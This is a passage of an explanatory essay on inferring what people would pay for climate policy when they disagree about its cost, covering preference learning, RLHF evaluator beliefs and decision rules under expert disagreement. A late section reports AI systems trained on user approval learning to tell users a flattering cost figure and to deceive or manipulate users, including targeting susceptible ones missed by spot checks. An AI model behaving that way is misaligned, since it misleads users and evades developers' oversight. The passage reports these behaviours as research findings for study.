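|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £300 | −£200 | No | No |
| £300 | £500 | −£200 | Yes | No |
| £500 | £700 | −£200 | Yes | Yes |

An analyst who sees only their choices can't tell them apart, although correcting their beliefs would lead to different results.

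The problem is worse when choices have consequences over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and AI researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. If someone faces a yes-or-no decision in ten possible situations, perfect data gives ten probabilities, one for each situation, but by the paper's count, the person's values, patience and beliefs about what each choice leads to involve 211 unknown numbers.

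Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. With a disputed cost, that would mean using the analyst's figure as everyone's believed cost, so correcting beliefs would never change an answer. Another common assumption fixes the value of one option, such as doing nothing. The formula above already treats a no as worth zero, but this doesn't separate w from b because both belong to the yes option.

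Some predictions don't require separating values from beliefs about cost. If everyone in the table came to expect a cost £100 lower, each would say yes 27% of the time. A system can therefore predict how people would respond to a £100 rebate they expected to receive, even if it can't predict what they would want at a cost of £200.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a set of goals and a "planner", which covers everything that turns goals into actions, including false beliefs and bad habits. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals, because one can always imagine a planner that ignores the goals and produces the observed behaviour.

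Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, isn't enough to identify what a person values. One of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour is that they want nothing and just happen to act that way. Reversing both a person's apparent goals and the way they choose actions to reach them also gives an explanation about as simple as the original one. If someone seems to want low bills and to pursue them sensibly, their behaviour fits equally well with wanting high bills and always doing the opposite of what would achieve them. Watching the person in more situations doesn't rule out this reversed explanation.

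Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones, but the problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on this being true.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. These assumptions directly affect how willingness to pay should be interpreted. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Most analysts would call that influence a mistake, but they couldn't establish this from the amounts alone.

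The basic model already makes the normative assumptions that people want the policy's benefits, dislike paying, and act sensibly on what they believe. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but still leave b unknown.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* infers beliefs together with preferences. It starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, degrees of impatience and levels of randomness. It then calculates how likely each combination was to produce the observed behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to update that combination's probability.

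In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. A shorter route passes a doughnut shop, so they may be avoiding temptation. Or they may have set out for a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. The program keeps both possibilities. The route suggests that they like noodles if they probably believed the noodle shop was open, but it reveals nothing about whether they like noodles if they knew it was closed.

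The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after showing them evidence that the walker preferred the café and knew what was open. Like the program, they favoured explanations based on temptation. The program's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but the walker was imaginary, so the comparison can't show that either was right about a real person.

For costs, this method is only as good as the analyst's initial view of people's beliefs. Suppose the analyst's initial view is that b is probably between £400 and £600, and the system estimates our respondent's w − b at −£200. It will then estimate that w is probably between £200 and £400. Thousands more answers would make the −£200 more precise but leave that range almost unchanged. A range is still better than a confident wrong answer, but this one doesn't settle whether the respondent would want the policy at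 £250.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this method and several related ones assume that the way a person chooses doesn't change over time. It studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. This could help with costs, because people learn about them from their bills. Suppose a household opposes a heating scheme, then pays £250 for its first year and decides to stay in. If it expects the same bill next year, its w is at least £250, whatever it believed before.

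### Learning people's mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn how people plan instead of relying on a theory of their mistakes. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take will choose the first explanation.

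The researchers simulated 12 kinds of walker on small grids that contained good and bad squares. Some walkers were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and half also chose partly at random. Different methods inferred which squares the walkers wanted to reach, and the researchers measured how much of the best possible score a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred goals:

| Method | Average share of the best score |
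|---|---|
| Assume walkers choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assume walkers make only random errors | 80% |
| Learn their mistakes from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learn their mistakes, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learn their mistakes with neither kind of help | 3% |

The last method failed even though it predicted behaviour well. For walkers who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the method that started from near-perfect planning. Similarly, a system could predict people's answers about net zero very well and still be badly wrong about what they would pay.

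Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's mistakes improved accuracy, but that using the neural networks this required reduced accuracy by more. With a perfect walker, an exact calculation achieved 98% of the best score, and the network trained on known goals achieved 87%. But their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation averaged only 72% and fell below 9% for two kinds of walker that chose partly at random.

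Known goals can also reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. Because the researchers knew this goal, they could use the direction of players' serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to win.

A survey could try something similar by asking about a scheme whose only benefit is a £300 cash payment. Someone who turns it down at a stated cost of £200 must expect to pay more than £300, or doubt that the payment will arrive. The analyst could then assume people distrust the stated cost of net zero to the same degree. That is a strong assumption because people may trust a simple cash scheme more than an energy policy.

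Later methods can handle far more data but, according to Rawat and Rust, still need assumptions of this kind. One of the newest infers readers' tastes from how they pay for serialised fiction, and it works partly because it assumes that stopping has a value of zero.

### Showing people what happens

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* makes the problem easier by asking people to compare short sequences of events instead of observing only their decisions. It gives each sequence the score

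score = r₁ + r₂ + … + V(end)

Each r is how good one step is for the person, and V is how well they expect things to go after the sequence ends. The r terms represent the person's goals, and V reflects their beliefs about the future.

Suppose someone wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly, but prefers that it move to the left edge, away from the treasure. They may wrongly believe that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right. A method that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. The new method can instead attribute the choice to V, the person's expectations about what happens next.

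In the simulation, two people shared a goal but held different beliefs. Even on a grid of only 25 squares, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to recover the goal to within about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both sequences in a comparison ended in the same place, because V was then the same for both and cancelled out.

Expected costs can cancel in the same way. If people expect two versions of a policy to have the same cost b, and value them at w₁ and w₂, their choice between them depends on (w₁ − b) − (w₂ − b) = w₁ − w₂. An analyst can learn from that choice which version they value more without knowing b, but not whether either version is worth £200 to them.

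The method assumes that people's goals depend only on things they can see in the sequence, and that their expectations depend only on where the sequence ends. It also assumes that they think early events have no lasting effect on the distant future. This last assumption fits climate policy badly, because carbon dioxide emitted today will keep warming the planet for centuries.

### Evaluators' beliefs in training from human feedback

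Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a system for producing the kind of output people prefer when they compare pairs. Later work on RLHF examines what evaluators believe about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. If evaluators overestimate the car's skill, their feedback could train a clumsy car to take the cliff road.

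To test whether such beliefs affect feedback, the researchers recruited 259 people and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

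People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The researchers excluded over 40% of participants and analysed only extremely confident answers, so the effect on ordinary evaluators is uncertain.

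Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief:

final performance ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the evaluator's error about the value of one action, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later results count. If δ is 1, the loss is at most 10 when γ is 0.9 and at most 100 when γ is 0.99, because the system may repeat the mistake many times. The proof assumes that evaluators compare single steps and never answer at random, and that the system learns each situation separately and follows every preference.

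For a single decision, γ is zero, so the loss can't exceed the error, including when the error is in a cost estimate. If an analyst underestimates a policy's cost to a respondent by £200, acting on that estimate can cost the respondent at most £200 more than the policy is worth to them.

When an evaluator makes several mistakes, the researchers put the largest one into the formula, which seems too optimistic. An evaluator who overrates one action by 1 and underrates a better one by 1 could choose the first even though it is worse by almost 2, so the true limit can be twice as high.

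Accurate beliefs don't always produce the best result in practice either. In one simulation, a system that moved at random 10% of the time scored 1.47 when evaluators knew this and 3.11 when they assumed it never moved at random. At the other three levels of randomness, the system scored best when evaluators had the correct belief.

Beliefs about cost could distort feedback in a similar way. An evaluator who expects net zero to cost £500 may prefer answers that argue against it, and a system trained on those preferences could learn that the evaluator cares little about the climate.

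More feedback won't necessarily correct this. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study systems that use an imperfect model to estimate something hidden, such as a user's intentions. They divide the error in what the system learns into three parts, which come from having too few comparisons, from the imperfect model, and from an adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. Collecting more comparisons removes the first part but not the error from the model. By the same logic, if a system thinks people expect to pay £50 less than they really do, it will underestimate w by £50 however many answers it collects.

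### Learning values without knowing the true cost

An analyst can find w by measuring b, without anyone knowing what the policy will really cost. If the three people in the table report that they expect £300, £500 and £700, the analyst can subtract £200 from each and recover their values. The reports need to be accurate, because any error in b produces an equal error in w.

Varying the cost can also reveal w, but only if people know the new cost and not just how much it has changed. A credible £100 rebate would raise the chance of a yes from 12% to 27% for all three people, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Suppose the government instead guaranteed to charge exactly £250 and cover any extra cost itself. For anyone who believed this, b would be £250. The person with a w of £100 would usually say no, while the other two would usually say yes. At a guaranteed £400, only the person with a w of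 £500 would usually say yes.

Rawat and Rust describe a related theorem, which shows that a person's choices in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their goals. As with the price guarantee, the analyst has to know what the person believes about each environment.

A guarantee, like Flores and Strong's idea of varying who pays for a project, suits a local project better than net zero, because taxpayers would have to cover any extra cost of net zero themselves. It would also suit a heat pump sold at a fixed price. Where a guarantee works, A and B can agree about what people value while still disagreeing about the true cost.

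### When dislike produces the belief

These methods become much less reliable when people expect a high cost because they already dislike the policy. Suppose half the public would pay up to £400 for the policy and expects it to cost £300. The other half would pay only £200 and expects it to cost £500 because they dislike it. The first half says yes to the policy and the second says no.

An analyst who assumes that beliefs about cost are unrelated to values will see that everyone who expects £300 approves and everyone who expects £500 objects, and conclude that both groups would pay between £300 and £500. The analyst will then predict unanimous support at a true cost of £250, when actual support would be 50%.

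The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* similarly starts by treating tastes and beliefs as independent. A researcher could allow the two to be related, but choices alone wouldn't show whether people dislike an option because they expect its cost to be high, or expect a high cost because they dislike the option.

Changing people's beliefs at random, as Douenne and Fabre did with the carbon tax dividend, can help, but only for people whose beliefs change.

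Someone who says the policy will cost £500 may also not be acting on that figure. They may privately expect it to cost £200, value it at less than that, and mention £500 because it sounds like a better reason to oppose it. An analyst who takes the £500 literally would conclude only that their w is probably below £500, when it is below £200. If the person accepted a guaranteed price of £250, the analyst could rule out a value below £200. A refusal could mean either that they value the policy at less than £250 or that they don't believe the guarantee.

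## How an AI system should act on people's values while experts disagree about cost

An AI system that has learned what people would pay for a policy still needs a way to act while experts disagree about its cost. Suppose it advises a government on a policy that would cost every household the same amount. Households would be willing to pay £380 a year for it on average, and three credible experts put the cost per household at £200, £300 and £600 a year. The system counts everyone's pounds equally and has no reason to trust one expert more than another. If the government adopts the policy, the average household gains £180, gains £80 or loses £220 a year, depending on which expert is right. If the government rejects it, nothing changes.

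### Five rules for the same decision

One of the rules below uses regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best possible choice. Adopting the policy leads to a regret of £220 if it costs £600, and rejecting it leads to a regret of £180 if it would have cost £200.

| Rule | What the system compares | Verdict | Average willingness to pay needed to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the weighted average | £380 with £367 | Adopt | Over £367 |
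| Choose the best worst case | A loss of £220 with no change | Reject | Over £600 |
| Minimise the largest regret | £220 with £180 | Reject | Over £400 |
| Act only where all estimates agree | Gains at £200 and £300, a loss at £600 | None | Over £600 |
| Learn the true cost first | An expected gain of £87 with one of £13 | Wait, if learning costs under £73 | Depends on what is learned |

These conflicts also arise with other numbers. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) gives an example in which a policymaker who relies on the best estimate is indifferent between two policies, while the worst-case rule favours one and the regret rule favours the other.

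Requiring all estimates to agree, as the belief-neutral criterion does, is the least controversial rule. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good whatever the facts are, and better in some cases. Choosing is harder when no option is best under every estimate, as is the case at £380.

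The worst-case rule ignores most of the system's information. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that when the status quo is certain and a policy might turn out worse, this rule always keeps the status quo. It would reject the policy even if the £600 estimate had only a 1% chance of being right. A trivial difference can also change the rule's choice. If the system adds a scenario in which a gas crisis costs households £2,000 without the policy and £1,990 with it, the crisis becomes the worst case for both options, and the rule adopts the policy to save £10. Infrastructure planners often compare regrets instead, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), partly because a disaster that is about equally bad either way then has little influence on the choice.

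But the regret rule depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. In a choice like this one, it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, £400. The £300 estimate doesn't affect the answer, and ten more experts agreeing with it wouldn't either, but a single new estimate of £900 would raise the midpoint to £550. The rule doesn't always favour caution about spending. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* used it to compare climate policies under different models and found that it favoured faster emissions cuts.

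The average uses every estimate, but it depends on how much weight each one gets. Here the decision reverses if the chance that £600 is right rises from 33% to just over 37%. The calculation also assumes that one of the three experts is right. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects to a similar assumption in earlier climate research, which compared six climate models as if one of them had to be correct. It proposes grading how far each model belongs in the set of possibilities, and allowing for possibilities that none of the models covers. If our system reserved a 10% chance for a cost of £900, the average would rise to £420 and the system would reject the policy.

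Averaging the experts' estimates still seems the best default, because the most extreme estimates determine the result under the worst-case and regret rules. But when four percentage points of doubt can reverse the decision, the system should first check whether it can find out more.

### What it is worth to learn the true cost

If the system could learn the true cost before deciding, it would recommend the policy at £200 or £300 and reject it at £600. The expected gain would be (£180 + £80 + £0) / 3, or about £87 a household. The expected gain from deciding now is £13, so learning the true cost is worth about £73 a year to each household, or £73 million a year for a million households.

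All of that value comes from finding out whether the cost is £600, since the policy is worth adopting at either £200 or £300. The value falls to about £41 if the study correctly identifies whether the cost is £600 only four times out of five.

Waiting also delays any gain from the policy. Suppose the policy would run for ten years and the government can't reverse it. Adopting it now brings an expected gain of £133 per household over the decade, compared with £780 from spending a year learning the true cost and then choosing correctly for the other nine. Deciding immediately would be better only if the research took more than eight years.

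But if the government could learn the cost from the first year's bills and then cancel the policy, starting now would be slightly better still, at £793. This advantage disappears if cancelling would cost more than £40 a household. Cancelling a trial of a new electricity tariff might cost less than that, but reversing the replacement of everyone's boiler would cost more.

### Keeping values and cost estimates apart

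A system that expects cost estimates to change can store its information in two parts:

1. One part records what people would pay for a described set of results, or equivalently how much they would gain or lose at each possible cost. It contains no verdicts.
2. The other lists the cost estimates, with each one's author, date, scope and weight, and whether it is still in use.
3. When someone asks for a verdict, the system combines the two and shows which estimates it used.

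Suppose the expert who said £600 finds an error and publishes £350 instead. The system replaces one entry. All three estimates are now below £380, so every rule in the table favours the policy, and nobody has to answer another survey question.

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) similarly puts an AI system's goals and its predictions about the world in separate modules, so that developers can retrain the predictions and keep the goals when the world changes.

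*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) compares policies across 42 combinations of six climate models and seven discount rates, treating both as things a planner could be wrong about. The paper acknowledges that its range of discount rates partly reflects disagreement about how much future people's welfare matters, so a system should store that part of the discount rate with people's values.

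Willingness to pay also depends on beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. A system that sees only her choice may conclude that she values vaccination for itself. He proposes calculating an outcome's value as its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they care about. If avoiding flu is worth £400 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine is worth £60 to her. If a later trial finds that it cuts the risk only to 15%, it would be worth £20 to her if she knew this. A system that had stored only the £60 couldn't make that correction. The £380 also depends on what households think the policy will achieve, so a thorough design would store how much they value those results too.

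### When a reward model combines the two

Many AI systems learn from a reward model, a program trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Suppose its training data comes from people who would pay £380 for the policy but have heard only the £600 estimate. They prefer answers that argue against the policy, and the model learns a score equivalent to a loss of £220. When the expert revises the estimate to £350, the score stays the same. The model doesn't store the £600 as a separate entry, so a developer can't find it and replace it. The developer can't work it out from the score either, because the score would be the same for any believed cost £220 above what people would pay.

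Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* how beliefs can enter a model of people's preferences. In one of their examples, two short journeys have the same number of steps, but one heads for the goal and the other leads away from it. If people judged only what happened during each journey, they would rate the two equally. They probably prefer the one that heads for the goal, because they judge how good the decisions were. A model trained on such preferences learns how far each action falls short of the best one available, which depends on how the world works as well as on what people want.

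Knox and colleagues prove that a system that mistakes this measure for people's goals will still act optimally if it has learned the measure perfectly. This helps explain why the usual training methods perform well. But their proof concerns a world that stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a reward learned from some kinds of training data can become almost worthless as a guide once the world works differently in enough situations. A reward model could therefore pass every test while experts accept the £600 estimate, then give bad advice after they abandon it.

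Separate storage doesn't help if the system keeps using old entries. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small language models numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when they saw the latest statement with three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 45% for one model and 88% for the other, and every new error repeated the outdated version. Many of the outdated statements were true and the updates were invented, which probably made the models more likely to give the old answers. A system may likewise keep using an old cost estimate if it appeared often in the system's training data.

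Stronger models have a related weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without help, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest marking outdated facts as inactive while keeping a record of their sources. It would be safer still to have ordinary software calculate the verdict from the active estimates and the language model only explain it.

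### Serving people who make different predictions

So far the system has counted everyone's interests equally. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that people with different beliefs might agree to something else. The economist John Harsanyi had proved that if people share the same beliefs, an agent serves them efficiently by giving each person's interests a fixed weight. A plan is efficient if no other plan would be better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for another.

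In Critch and Russell's example of differing beliefs, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of benefit from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 27, so both prefer the bet even though neither cares about the colour.

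In general, an efficient agent judges each option by each person's own beliefs and adjusts the weights as events unfold:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

Suppose optimists think the policy has an 80% chance of costing £200 and a 20% chance of costing £600, while pessimists think the reverse. The two groups start with equal weights. If the policy costs £600, the optimists' weight falls to 20% and the pessimists' rises to 80%. If the optimists are as wrong about a second policy, their weight drops to about 6%. The optimists would have accepted this way of adjusting weights at the start because they expected to gain weight.

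The result describes efficient agreements but doesn't show that they are fair. Critch and Russell assume that everyone knows the plan and the others' beliefs, and still doesn't want to change their own. Two energy companies with good forecasters might meet that condition, but a household doesn't if it took its £200 figure from a misleading advert and never heard of the £600 estimate. It made no bet, yet it would lose influence over decisions unrelated to energy because somebody deceived it. Poorer households might lose the most influence if they have less time to study forecasts.

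A bet can be wasteful even if everyone accepts it. Alice and Bob's bet always produces 30 units of benefit in total, while splitting the cake produces 40, so the bet fails the belief-neutral criterion if Alice and Bob count equally.

For public decisions, it is better if successful predictions change how much a forecaster's estimates count, but not how much anyone's interests count. If the expert who estimates £600 keeps making accurate forecasts, that expert's estimate should count for more, but households that believed the cost was £200 should still have their £380 counted in full. This gives up the extra benefit that people expect from betting, so people who are confident in their forecasts may prefer a different system.

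### Whether the system should use its own estimate

The system may also be able to estimate the cost itself, as AI forecasters were very good by late 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. In September, an AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance, though professionals took the top four individual places. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second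 quarter of 2025.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Not So Fast*, by the human superforecasting company Good Judgment, objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster on ForecastBench clearly beat the market price it was given, and 442 did worse. A system estimating the cost of a new policy usually has no market price to use.

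Estimating a policy's cost is also harder than ordinary forecasting, because it requires comparing what would happen with and without the policy, often decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts thought they were still behind top superforecasters on "what if" questions. Researchers are testing whether AI can predict the effects of single changes in a strategy game, where they can replay the same situation with and without each change. The cost of slowing AI down may be especially hard to forecast, since both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year.

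Suppose the system nevertheless has a good record and estimates the cost at £250. The argument for using that figure is the same as for using the experts' best estimate. If the policy really costs £250 and the government rejects it because of a less accurate figure, the average household loses £130 a year.

The objection is that people couldn't check the estimate. AI forecasters can explain their reasoning, which is useful for persuading decision-makers, according to Hindustan Times, but a persuasive explanation may still be wrong. In the immigration experiment with AI analysts, most reports looked sound even though the systems' assigned beliefs had influenced the results. An undetected error would also affect everyone who used the system, whereas human experts are more likely to make different mistakes. Kurata and Nakamura add a theoretical reason for restraint. If every expert considers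 the same set of probabilities plausible, their conditions, together with an earlier one from Danan and colleagues, require society to use exactly that set. Narrowing it would imply knowledge that none of the experts has.

People rely on weather forecasts even though few can check the models, because anyone can see whether it rained. The system could earn trust in the same way by publishing forecasts of next year's heat pump prices and electricity bills. If these proved accurate, that would justify giving weight to its estimates of similar costs. Even very accurate short-term forecasts would justify giving much less weight to its estimate of a policy's cost in 2050.

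The system should add its own estimate to the list with a label, and show the verdict both with and without it. Giving all four estimates equal weight lowers the average from £367 to about £338. The verdict stays the same at a willingness to pay of £380, but at £350 it changes from reject to adopt, and people should know that the system's own figure caused the change.

### When approval rewards a convenient figure

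When experts offer a range of cost estimates, an AI system can mislead people by choosing which estimate each person hears. It can tell someone who likes the policy that one expert puts the cost at £200, and tell an opponent that another puts it at £600. Both statements are true, and both users are likely to be pleased. If developers train the system on users' approval, it can learn to do this without anyone intending it. The system would then "correct" people's beliefs without changing any of their answers, and its high approval ratings would look like evidence that it understood its users.

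Several experiments make this risk credible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven families of language models in which, on average, the models agreed about 64% of the time when a user stated a wrong opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

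Telling a system to be honest may not be enough. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win votes in simulated elections. The models' vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation rose by 22.3%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Fact-checking might catch invented claims, but it would miss a biased choice among three published estimates.

A developer could compare what users believe about cost with what similar people who didn't use the system believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a similar comparison for values. It says that a system has an incentive to push people towards certain values if they would probably end up with those values under any of the system's best strategies, but not if it left them alone. If supporters usually leave a conversation believing the cost is £200 and opponents leave believing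 it is £600, while similar non-users believe something in between, the system is probably choosing figures to please its users.

### Safeguards and the delay they cause

The most direct protection is to fix the list of estimates and their weights before asking anyone what they want, so that the system can't choose a figure to suit the answer. This adds little delay if suitable estimates already exist. If they don't, getting them could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, which is what Astral Codex Ten gives as the time and price of hiring a team of superforecasters. A four-week delay would cost the average household about £1 at the expected gain of £13 a year, or £14 if the £200 estimate is right. Some estimates will change after the list is fixed, but because they are stored separately from people's answers, the system can finish the survey and then recalculate.

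Showing everyone the whole range of cost estimates takes only a few more seconds and makes selective quotation harder, though people may still remember only the figure they like. Developers can also train the part of the system that supplies the estimates by rewarding accurate forecasts instead of using approval ratings. This wouldn't delay users, but developers couldn't reward a forecast of 2032 bills until 2032.

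The slowest safeguard is to let people decide for themselves when the answer depends on which cost estimate is right, though for personal advice this may take only a minute. If someone would pay up to £380 a year for a heating scheme, the system can tell them that it is worth having at £200 or £300 a year but not at £600, and let them decide whether to take the risk. In the support schedule used earlier, 55% of people would accept a cost of £200 and about 30% would accept £600, interpolating linearly between the nearest costs. The system would therefore need to ask only the 25% or so who would accept the lower cost but not the higher one.

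A national vote could take a year to organise. The average household would lose £180 from that delay if the policy costs £200, or £80 if it costs £300, but would save £220 if it costs £600. A vote can also change the result, even if it doesn't settle what the policy costs. The same support schedule is consistent with people being willing to pay £380 on average, if the fifth who would pay at least £800 would pay an average of £960. At a cost of £300, the average household would then gain £80 a year, but only about 48% of people would want the policy. A government that returns the choice to the public has to accept that voters may reject a policy that would benefit the average household.
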